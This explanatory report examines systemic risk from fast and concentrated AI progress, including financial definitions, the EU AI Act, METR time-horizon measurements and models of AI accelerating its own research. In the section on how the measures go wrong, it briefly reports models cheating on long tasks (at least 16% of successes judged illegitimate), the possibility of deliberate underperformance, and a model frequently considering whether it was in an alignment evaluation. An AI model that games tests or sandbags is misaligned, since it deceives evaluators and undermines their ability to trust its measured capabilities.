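# Systemic risk from rapid growth in AI capability: mechanisms and how they are measured

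## What systemic risk is, and why the speed and concentration of AI progress bear on it

Systemic risk is the risk that a system as a whole stops performing its function. The term comes from banking, where the failure of one bank loses money for its owners and some of its creditors, but the failure of the banking system can leave a whole country without payments and credit. From the early 2000s, writers on risk also applied the term to health care, transport, telecommunications and the climate, and in 2024 the European Union included it in its law on artificial intelligence. For AI, the worry is that the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) could improve so fast, or stay in so few hands, that finance, digital infrastructure, the wider economy or political institutions break down.

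### From bank failures to a legal definition

Kaufman and Scott (2003), in *What Is Systemic Risk*, described systemic risk as "the risk or probability of breakdowns in an entire system". They said it shows up as many parts failing together, as when banks fail in clusters or the prices of many securities drop at once. They also found that people used the term for three different processes. The first is a big shock that hits most of an economy at nearly the same time. The second is a chain reaction, in which Bank A defaults on a debt to Bank B, the loss exceeds B's capital, and B then defaults on Bank C. Only Bank A need have suffered the original shock. The third is what Kaufman and Scott call a common shock or reassessment shock. When one bank fails, depositors and lenders don't know who else holds the same bad assets, so they pull their money from every bank that looks similar while they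 find out, even if the banks owe each other nothing.

An AI version of each is easy to imagine. The big shock could be a model outage that stops work at thousands of firms. A chain reaction could start when one company's software agent passes a bad output to another company's agent, which passes it on in turn. In a reassessment, customers might learn of a hidden flaw in one model and abandon every model built the same way.

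Kaufman and Scott found little if any evidence that the insolvency of one American bank directly causes solvent banks to fail, though much of the literature describes such chain reactions. Trouble spread almost exclusively to banks that held similar assets and faced the same shock. If AI behaves like banking in this respect, similarity between users will matter more than the contracts that link them.

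By 2008 companies were raising most of their money directly from capital markets, and Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, argued that a definition centred on banks had become too narrow. Schwarcz defines systemic risk as the risk that a shock, such as the failure of a market or an institution, sets off either a chain of further failures or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions, making capital more expensive or harder to get. A chain of losses that doesn't affect the cost or availability of capital therefore doesn't count. Schwarcz also distinguishes systemic risk from systematic risk, the ordinary market risk that affects nearly all investors and can't be diversified away. A fall in AI shares that hurts every investor is systematic, and it becomes systemic if it sets off failures or losses that make capital more expensive or harder to get.

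The European Union's legal definition is looser and doesn't require a chain. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), which set up the European Systemic Risk Board to watch over the financial system, covers any "risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously damage the real economy and the working of the internal market. The 2008 financial crisis didn't produce agreement on a definition either. In *Defining Systemic Risk Operationally*, the economist John Taylor asked whether anyone could use the term to identify dangerous firms in advance, and found it as "vague and amorphous" as when Kaufman and Scott wrote six years earlier.

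### The AI Act's definition

Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must significantly affect the Union market, through either the models' reach or harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale from the model's developer to products that others build on the model. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation has them.

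An amendment to the Act did not change this wording. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Its final text (Council of the European Union, 2026) changes only one existing definition in Article 3, that of a safety component, and adds two definitions of company size.

Finance locates systemic risk in the links between institutions, while the AI Act locates it in the abilities of a single component. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) think the Act's approach is a mistake, and much of their argument concerns the word "specific" in its definition. If the word means that only the most advanced models carry a given type of risk, almost nothing qualifies, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation. If it means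 that the most advanced models have the ability in question, nearly everything qualifies, including plain text generation. They conclude, with some reluctance, that the law supports an intermediate reading, under which the risk must be markedly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. Because rates of false output fall as models improve, mass-produced falsehood, which they consider a systemic risk, fits this definition only narrowly, if at all. A modest model embedded deep in critical infrastructure may also fall outside it.

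The AI Act's drafters did consider how widely people use a model, since Recital 110 describes systemic risks as rising with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislator may have good reasons to confine duties to a few large developers, but they object that the drafters wrote a choice about whom to regulate into the definition of the risk itself.

### Four criteria and four levels

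In place of the Act's test, Hacker and colleagues draw four criteria from definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems. They ask how much of the system the damage reaches (scale), whether there is a collective harm over and above the sum of the individual ones, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether the system is so interconnected that failures cascade in ways nobody can fully predict (complexity). They then distinguish four levels at which AI could produce such a harm:

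1. A single model that very many services rely on. A bias in it turns up in hiring, lending and content moderation alike.
2. Several models that fail in step, for instance because developers trained them on similar data, so that traders who use different products still sell at the same moment.
3. A model built into a large platform, where recommendation algorithms spread and reinforce what the model produces. Their example is the production of non-consensual sexual images by the model Grok on the social network X.
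4. A model built into an institution such as a police force, a court or a bank, where its errors shape decisions that people cannot easily escape.

One of their cases shows how a harm can be severe without being systemic. ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children. The harm to him may be impossible to undo completely, so it may well meet the criterion of irreversibility. But it affected only one person, caused no collective harm, and led to no further failures. Hacker and colleagues say that such errors may not be systemic as long as they remain exceptional. They see the risk as systemic once false output becomes so common that people stop trusting news or courts can no longer rely on evidence, because people can then no longer depend on a shared source of information.

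The criteria work better as a list of questions than as a test. They have no cut-off values, and when Hacker and colleagues apply them to three contentious cases (discrimination at scale, false output, and AI's environmental footprint), all three qualify as systemic. If every case meets the criteria, they are not much help in ranking dangers. Under the narrower definition used here, the assessor would still have to name the system and the function it would lose, however large the harm.

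The loss can be sudden or gradual. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) counts both a blackout caused by a mistake in an AI-run power grid and the slow polarisation of society through social media as systemic risks. It also stresses that harm can emerge from the interaction of AI agents when no single agent has malfunctioned. Its evidence consists of scenarios and a review of earlier work, which show what kinds of harm to look for but not how often they occur.

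### The parts of a systemic event

To measure systemic risk, it helps to divide an event into a shock, the exposure of those it might hurt, contagion, amplification and recovery.

The shock is the event that starts the trouble. It can be large, like a war, or small, like a faulty software update. Exposure is how much each firm, sector or country stands to lose if a given bank, supplier or model fails. Its importance depends on its size relative to the reserves that can absorb the loss. Contagion is the spread of the failure from one part of the system to others through the links between them.

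The collapse of Continental Illinois in 1984 shows that these three don't always occur together. It was the seventh biggest bank in the United States, and nearly 2,300 other banks had deposits with it or had lent it money. The shock was big and the links were widespread, but most of the exposures were small relative to the capital of the banks that held them. Kaufman and Scott cite a calculation by congressional staff that 27 banks would have become insolvent if creditors had lost sixty cents on the dollar, more than ten times the actual loss, and none if they had lost ten cents. The government protected all the creditors, so this was never tested. Still, on these numbers, a count of connections would have badly overstated the danger.

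Amplification is feedback that makes the damage larger than the original loss. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its bonds, and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The Federal Reserve feared how the fund's trading partners would react if the fund defaulted too. In the account that Schwarcz quotes, they would all have rushed to close their positions at once, and prices would have moved sharply against them, forcing further sales. The Federal Reserve brokered a settlement before this predicted spiral could begin.

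Recovery, the return to normal working, determines how long the function stays lost. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Defining Systemic Risk* (2009) defines systemic risk as a shift to a much worse equilibrium, which feedback then holds in place, making recovery difficult. Even without such feedback, recovery can be slow for practical reasons. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows machines, and staff had to repair each one by hand.

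### Why speed matters

New capabilities arrive before defences, firms and rules have adjusted to them. The time in between is the adaptation lag. If a measure of capability doubles every $d$ months and adjustment takes $L$ months, the measure grows by a factor of $2^{L/d}$ before the adjustment is ready. Because the lag is in the exponent, the same bureaucratic delay that did little harm with a slow technology can become a serious problem with a fast one.

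The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The technical standards and the national authorities came late, and the amended text from the Council of the European Union moves the date to December 2027 for one group of systems and August 2028 for another. Over the shorter delay of sixteen months, a measure that doubles every eight months would quadruple, and one that doubles every four months would grow sixteenfold. These doubling times are invented, and a doubled test score need not mean doubled danger. Hacker and colleagues also warn that the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to the current frontier, may go out of date before enforcement catches up.

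Defenders have AI too. A tool that helps attackers find software flaws also helps the people who write the patches, and if $L$ shrinks in proportion to $d$, the ratio stays the same. Whether $L$ shrinks is an empirical question that a growth rate alone cannot settle, and the answer probably differs between a software company and a parliament.

The speed of AI progress is often confused with the speed at which losses spread or markets react. Kaufman and Scott discuss the speed of contagion, which is measured in minutes or days. The faster losses spread between banks, the less chance each bank has to protect itself after the shock, and the more it needs protection in place beforehand. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, likewise mean fast trading and fast reactions when they list speed among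 the features of AI that could worsen a crisis. AI could progress rapidly for years without making any market react faster, and older trading programs were already able to produce a flash crash in 2010.

### Why concentration matters, and why it is a separate variable

Concentration brings two largely separate dangers. The first is shared dependence, where many users rely on the same model, supplier or software component, so an error or outage affects them all at once. Cecchetti and colleagues report that thousands of companies use AI models that trace back to a very small number of providers, and cite an October 2025 estimate that ChatGPT had more than 60% of generative AI subscriptions. The second is model uniformity, which they rightly list separately, because having several suppliers offers less protection if their models share a flaw.

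The other danger is unequal power. A company or government that holds most of the capability can set terms for everyone else, refuse access, or use the capability against rivals and citizens. This can happen even if the model works perfectly for whoever controls it, so an engineer who looks only for outages and errors will miss it.

Speed and concentration can vary independently. Suppose progress is fast and developers publish their models for anyone to run. No single supplier can then disrupt the whole economy, but attackers get each new ability as soon as defenders do, and the adaptation lag is the main concern. Cecchetti and colleagues note a similar trade-off, in which decentralised models would relieve concentration but could also escape oversight. Now suppose the technology hardly changes while everyone depends on one or two suppliers. Personal computers are close to this case, since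 by their figure around 90% run on operating systems from Microsoft or Apple. Widespread failures can still happen without rapid progress, and the CrowdStrike update that caused one involved no advanced technology.

Speed and concentration may reinforce each other. Frontier models are extremely expensive to develop, which keeps the number of developers small, and a developer who can use its own models to build better ones might pull further ahead. Fast progress can also cause a leading developer to lose its lead. These are hypotheses, and an assessor who combines speed and concentration into a single score cannot test them. The two also require different remedies. A hospital that cannot patch its software in time needs longer to adjust, while one with only one possible supplier needs an alternative.

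### The order of an assessor's work

After defining the terms, the assessor measures how fast capability is growing and tests whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. The next step is to examine the channels, the causal paths from capability to harm, which are easier to handle one at a time. They are software flaws that attackers find faster than anyone can fix them, failures common to the many users of a few models, changed expectations that move markets, credit and jobs, and the power of those who hold most of the capability. It makes sense only after this to estimate how far a failure would spread and how the channels might combine, and to ask whether the data can show that one thing caused another. Throughout, the assessor must keep measurements apart from simulations, and both apart from arguments by comparison. Comparisons with past crises therefore come late, when there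 are findings to check them against. The assessor then sets thresholds for action and judges what the evidence supports and what would settle the remaining questions.

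## Measuring how fast AI capability is growing

The best-known estimate of how fast frontier models are improving comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human expert when the model can complete it at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually works several times faster than the expert, so its time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can complete rather than how long it can run unattended.

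### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, in which one very slow person counts for less than in an ordinary average. For tasks without a reliable human time, METR mostly relies on experts' estimates.

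The model then gets a set of tools and makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that earned the points by cheating, and rescore them. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic curve to that fall, using the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls off. When $t=h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon.

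Finally, METR plots the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and its slope gives the doubling time.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, but this success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

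### From seven months to under four

In March 2025, METR published its first trend, which showed the horizon doubling about every seven months across 13 models released since 2019. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated the doubling time at around 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point.

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated its estimates. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. On the new tasks, GPT-4 (2023) had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

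Forecasters underestimated this growth. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's May 2026 risk report kept the figure of about 12 hours for public models and judged that the companies' unreleased models were probably at 16 hours or more. The tasks could measure only up to about 16 hours, and that same month METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

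The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That puts the frontier above Cotra's January guess and below the March one, with a few weeks of the year left. But most of the human completion times in the new collection are estimates, so the working week is a rough figure.

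### The Epoch Capabilities Index and a doubling time for cyber tasks

A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because models score near zero when it is new and eventually reach near full marks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. This is like comparing pupils who sat different exams, which works if enough of them sat more than one.

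Ho and colleagues set out the statistics in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model $m$ gets one capability number $C_m$, and each benchmark $k$ gets a difficulty $D_k$ and a slope $a_k$. The expected score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(C_m-D_k)}}$$

and the fitting procedure looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero, and a model at 174 is not "3% more capable" than one at 169.

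Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score on the index had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra then held the record at 169. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, and a week later Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The five-point rise from 169 to 174 is about four months' progress at the earlier rate. The index rises by a steady number of points while the time horizon doubles, but the two can still agree because steady doubling is a straight line on the logarithmic scale METR uses.

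Neither measure is specific to security, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, times experts on cyber tasks in much the same way as METR. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. That estimate predates all the models released in 2026.

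### Choices that change the answer

An assessor who wants a single number has to make several choices, and the choice of success rate affects the result most. In the May 2026 report, public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only about an hour and a half. If one curve passes through both points, $b$ is two thirds and the 99% horizon is about 44 seconds. This is an extrapolation, since METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Still, it suggests how far these models were from the reliability that a bank or a power grid expects. An attacker who can try again after each failure may need a success rate of only 50%, or much less.

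The choice of success threshold matters less for the growth rate. METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%, so the ratio between the two time horizons stays roughly constant. An eightfold gap equals three doublings, or about a year of growth at the recent pace.

METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but time horizons differed greatly between domains. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An assessor studying a given risk channel should use data from the domain closest to it, even when that domain has less data.

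Choosing a later start date can more than halve the estimated doubling time. In the January figures, it falls from 196 days with a 2019 start to 89 days with a 2024 start. A later start describes current growth better, but it leaves fewer models to fit, and an unusually fast year is easier to mistake for a trend. It seems best to report estimates from at least two start dates.

Measured capability also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. The May report put their 80% horizon at three to four hours, more than twice the figure for public models. Public models are the right ones for estimating what criminals can rent today. Unreleased models give earlier warning, but outsiders see them only when a company allows it.

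### Telling one trend from an acceleration

The points on METR's chart stay close to a straight line if capability keeps doubling at the same pace, and bend upwards if the pace is rising. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a linear trend or a hyperbolic one, in which doubling times keep getting shorter. Doubling times have been shorter since then, which looks like an upward bend, but the way the chart is made can also produce one.

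METR's estimate of the doubling time changed when it changed the tasks. For models since 2023, the故old collection of tasks gave 165 days and the new one gave 131, although the models were mostly the same. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the growth trend steeper.

The time-horizon scale itself may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes a human. In these estimates, difficulty for the AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed this easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7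 Sonnet in early 2025, whose horizon METR puts at an hour, so some of the apparent speed-up in those years may be an artefact. The easy stretch can't explain the growth after that. Opus 4.5 arrived nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a horizon more than five times as long, a doubling every 3.7 months. That rate is based on only two models, but it agrees with METR's November figure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how errors in the human task times affect METR's estimates, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few or no people had completed. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. An error that multiplies all task times by the same factor changes every model's horizon by that factor, so the doubling time stays the same. If the factor grew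 with task length, the doubling time would change. This could happen if METR's harder tasks went to stronger experts, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

A one-off jump is harder to rule out. If a developer releases a much larger model, the trend line shifts up once and then continues at its old slope. For the first few months, this looks just like an acceleration. Researchers can tell the two apart only from the results of later models, which run parallel to the old line after a jump and move further above it after an acceleration.

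METR estimates that progress on Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI, has accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). For capabilities more broadly, METR estimates that the rate of progress has roughly doubled, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replots the AECI data and finds that they also fit a substantial jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Both readings of the AECI data include some acceleration, but they differ over how much. Outsiders can't take the comparison much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent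 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Whether AI's own contribution to research caused the change is a separate question.

### How the measures go wrong

Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January collection take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under three hours to over twelve. Cotra gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and explains that the model had nearly saturated the test. It solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Once a model passes most of the hard tasks, few remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half, so the upper end of the estimate is close to guesswork.

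Writing longer test tasks improves measurement only up to a point. Cotra argues that time horizons may stop being meaningful at several weeks of work. Five people can't usefully split the work of fixing one small bug, but they can divide a month-long software project fairly well, and a year-long one nearly always. An agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore make progress on projects of any size by delegating the parts. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, since someone still has to understand the whole project. If it works even partly, a time horizon in hours will understate what teams of agents can do.

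METR's tasks are also better defined than real work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. METR reports that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole. The November update included some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Even so, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. There are too few of these judgment-based tasks to estimate a growth rate.

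Companies have begun to publish data on their own staff's use of AI, with similar results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. A 46% success rate at that length suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours, far short of a working week.

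Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80%-success horizon for real work at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine inside Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Those longer estimates were converted from Epoch AI's index rather than measured by METR on those models. METR's human experts were also new to each task, so the same job counts as longer on METR's scale than it would for an employee who knows the code. These differences could explain part of the gap, but they don't obviously explain why OpenAI's internal horizon, by Naam's account, grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. If the gap is widening, progress on tests overstates progress at work, though a constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether it is widening, but this is the objection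 an assessor should follow most closely.

Models can also distort test results. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers judged that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Such cheating inflates the measured horizon unless someone catches it. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately underperform. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That evaluation tested conduct rather than ability, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily underperform on it, but recognition does make a low score harder to trust.

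### What a doubling time means for a rule-maker

If a regulator needs 18 months to propose, consult on and adopt a rule, the adaptation lag $L$ is 18 months, and the growth factor $2^{L/d}$ from the previous section becomes $2^{18/d}$.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | AISI, cyber tasks, December 2025 | 5-fold |
| 7 months | METR, models since 2019 | 6-fold |
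| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 18-fold |
| 4 months | the same figure, rounded | 23-fold |
| 3.6 months | METR, November 2026 | 32-fold |
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | about 70-fold |

Small differences in the doubling time produce large differences in total growth. Rounding 131 days to four months raises growth from 18-fold to 23-fold, and METR's own interval for that estimate, 107 to 161 days, gives a range of 11-fold to 35-fold. A rule that names a fixed level of capability could therefore be badly out of date on the day it takes effect, and a regulator would do better to plan for the range than for any single estimate.

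A 6-fold or 23-fold rise in the time horizon does not imply an equal rise in risk. On the curve from the May 2026 figures, with $b$ at two thirds, a model with a one-hour horizon has an 18% chance of completing an attack that would take a skilled person ten hours. The chance is 42% with a six-hour horizon and 64% with a 23-hour horizon, so a 23-fold rise in the horizon multiplies the chance of success by less than four.

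Ten independent attempts, each with an 18% chance of success, give an 86% chance of at least one success, so a patient attacker may not need the longer horizon. But real attempts are not independent. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and retrying doesn't help with those.

The amount of harm also depends on who uses the model, what defences they meet and how much the victims stand to lose, none of which the time horizon measures. An increase in the horizon from 6 to 23 hours could matter a great deal if a serious attack takes 10 hours of skilled work. If the attack takes 10 minutes, the shorter horizon was already enough, and if it takes a year, the longer one probably still isn't.

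## Testing whether AI is speeding up its own development

If AI progress has sped up since late 2025, AI itself may be part of the cause. Frontier developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and look for better training methods. Better methods produce better models, which can then do more of the research. If this loop is strong enough, it could turn steady growth into a jump. But developers have also been hiring people and buying chips very quickly, which can speed up progress without the loop. Faster progress alone therefore doesn't show that AI caused it.

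### The feedback loop and its threshold

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 for innovation in general. Let $A$ be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful work a given amount of computing power can do, and let $R$ be the research effort that goes into improving it. In its usual form, the growth rate of $A$ is

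$$g_A=\delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

where $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ is the return to effort and $\beta$ is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If $R$ stays fixed, growth slows down as the easy ideas run out. Companies have kept it going by adding researchers.

Unlike human researchers, AI systems that do research run on the software they improve. If a new method halves the computing power a model needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it. Research effort then rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1, even with AI doing all the research.

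Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the first doubling of $A$ takes a year. If $\lambda$ is 1.2, each doubling takes 87% as long as the one before, and ten doublings take just under six years. If $\lambda$ is 0.7, each takes 123% as long as the one before, and ten take about 30 years. If the equation held indefinitely, $A$ would become infinite in under eight years in the first case. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), notes that frictions usually slow such growth into an S-curve long before that, but that nobody knows at what point this would happen for AI research.

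Progress can still jump when the ratio is below 1. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.7 and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by ten, progress becomes five times as fast and then gradually slows. $A$ doubles almost eight times in under four years before progress returns to one doubling a year. An assessor who checks only whether the loop sustains itself would miss this case.

### Less warning and a sudden lead

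A jump is a systemic concern partly because it leaves less time to react. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) considers a developer whose software improvements halve the computing power needed for training every year. If AI tripled that pace, the requirement would fall to an eighth in one year, which the note compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without more computing power. Safety tests would go out of date sooner, and a whistleblower might have too little time to raise the alarm. A regulator who relied on last year's doubling time would underestimate how far capability would grow during the adaptation lag.

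The other concern is that one company could suddenly pull ahead. Chips take time to make and buy, so a company can usually rule this out by estimating how many chips a rival has. Software improvements are much harder to see from outside. Forethought argues that companies that can't tell how far ahead their rivals are may decide they must rush to avoid falling behind, and become less careful.

Software is only one source of growth, however. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these give roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. If the two hardware trends held steady, software would have to improve about three times as fast to double the overall pace. METR estimates that the pace of progress has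 roughly doubled. If AI-driven software research were the only cause, its effect would have to be very large. Extra chips or a one-off gain from a larger model probably explain some of the increase.

### Estimates of the ratio

Researchers can't observe $\lambda$ or $\beta$, but they can estimate $\lambda/\beta$ from past growth. If software has improved at a steady rate, growing effort must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, $\lambda/\beta$ equals the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth rate of $R$. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that AI efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two figures is 1.07. The paper also collects earlier estimates, and the last column below shows what each would imply if $\beta$ were 1.

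| Basis | Central estimate of λ/β | Range | Each doubling compared with the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 113% |
| AI efficiency, several sources (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 95% |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 87% |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 84% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 54% |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* puts the ratio between 1 and 4 and concludes that the loop is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. At 1.07, the acceleration would be so gradual that it could take years to detect. If the ratio were 1.89 and the first doubling took one year, most of the acceleration would happen within about two years of that doubling.

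Tadepalli objects that the standard model treats enough weak researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, AI must become efficient enough, fast enough, to keep expanding the supply of AI labour. The share of research tasks that AI can do at all must also grow fast enough that the tasks left to humans don't hold up the rest.

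Tadepalli estimates the return for the second condition at 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's time horizons and the human completion times of METR's tasks. In simulations that vary all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the input ranges were chosen to span the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that the result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. Both conditions hold in none of the draws where efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth and in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

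### Whether scarce computing power would stop the loop

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. If a million AI researchers had to wait for the same chips, most of them would add little. Tadepalli's model deliberately leaves out the computing power used for experiments, so its results can't be used to answer this objection.

The debate turns on how easily researchers can replace computing power. The standard way to write research effort is

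$$R=\left(\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)N^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $K$ is computing power for experiments, $N$ is the number of researchers (human or AI), and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing power. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how far companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change. If $\sigma$ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce chips, and the threshold for $\lambda/\beta$ stays at 1. If it is below 1, even an unlimited number of researchers can't push effort past a ceiling that $K$ sets.

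The height of the ceiling depends on $\sigma$. Suppose $\gamma$ is one half and $K$ and $N$ start out equal. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, unlimited researchers would only double research effort. With $\sigma$ at 0.8, they would raise it sixteenfold, which is enough for a serious jump before the loop stalls. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. Epoch AI adds that inputs in other parts of the economy often can't replace each other easily, and that this should count as evidence about AI too.

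Even in the borderline case, where $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the relevant ratio shrinks to $(1-\gamma)\lambda/\beta$, which makes the loop harder to sustain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. If researchers also account for about a third of the weight in research effort, every central estimate in the table falls well below 1.

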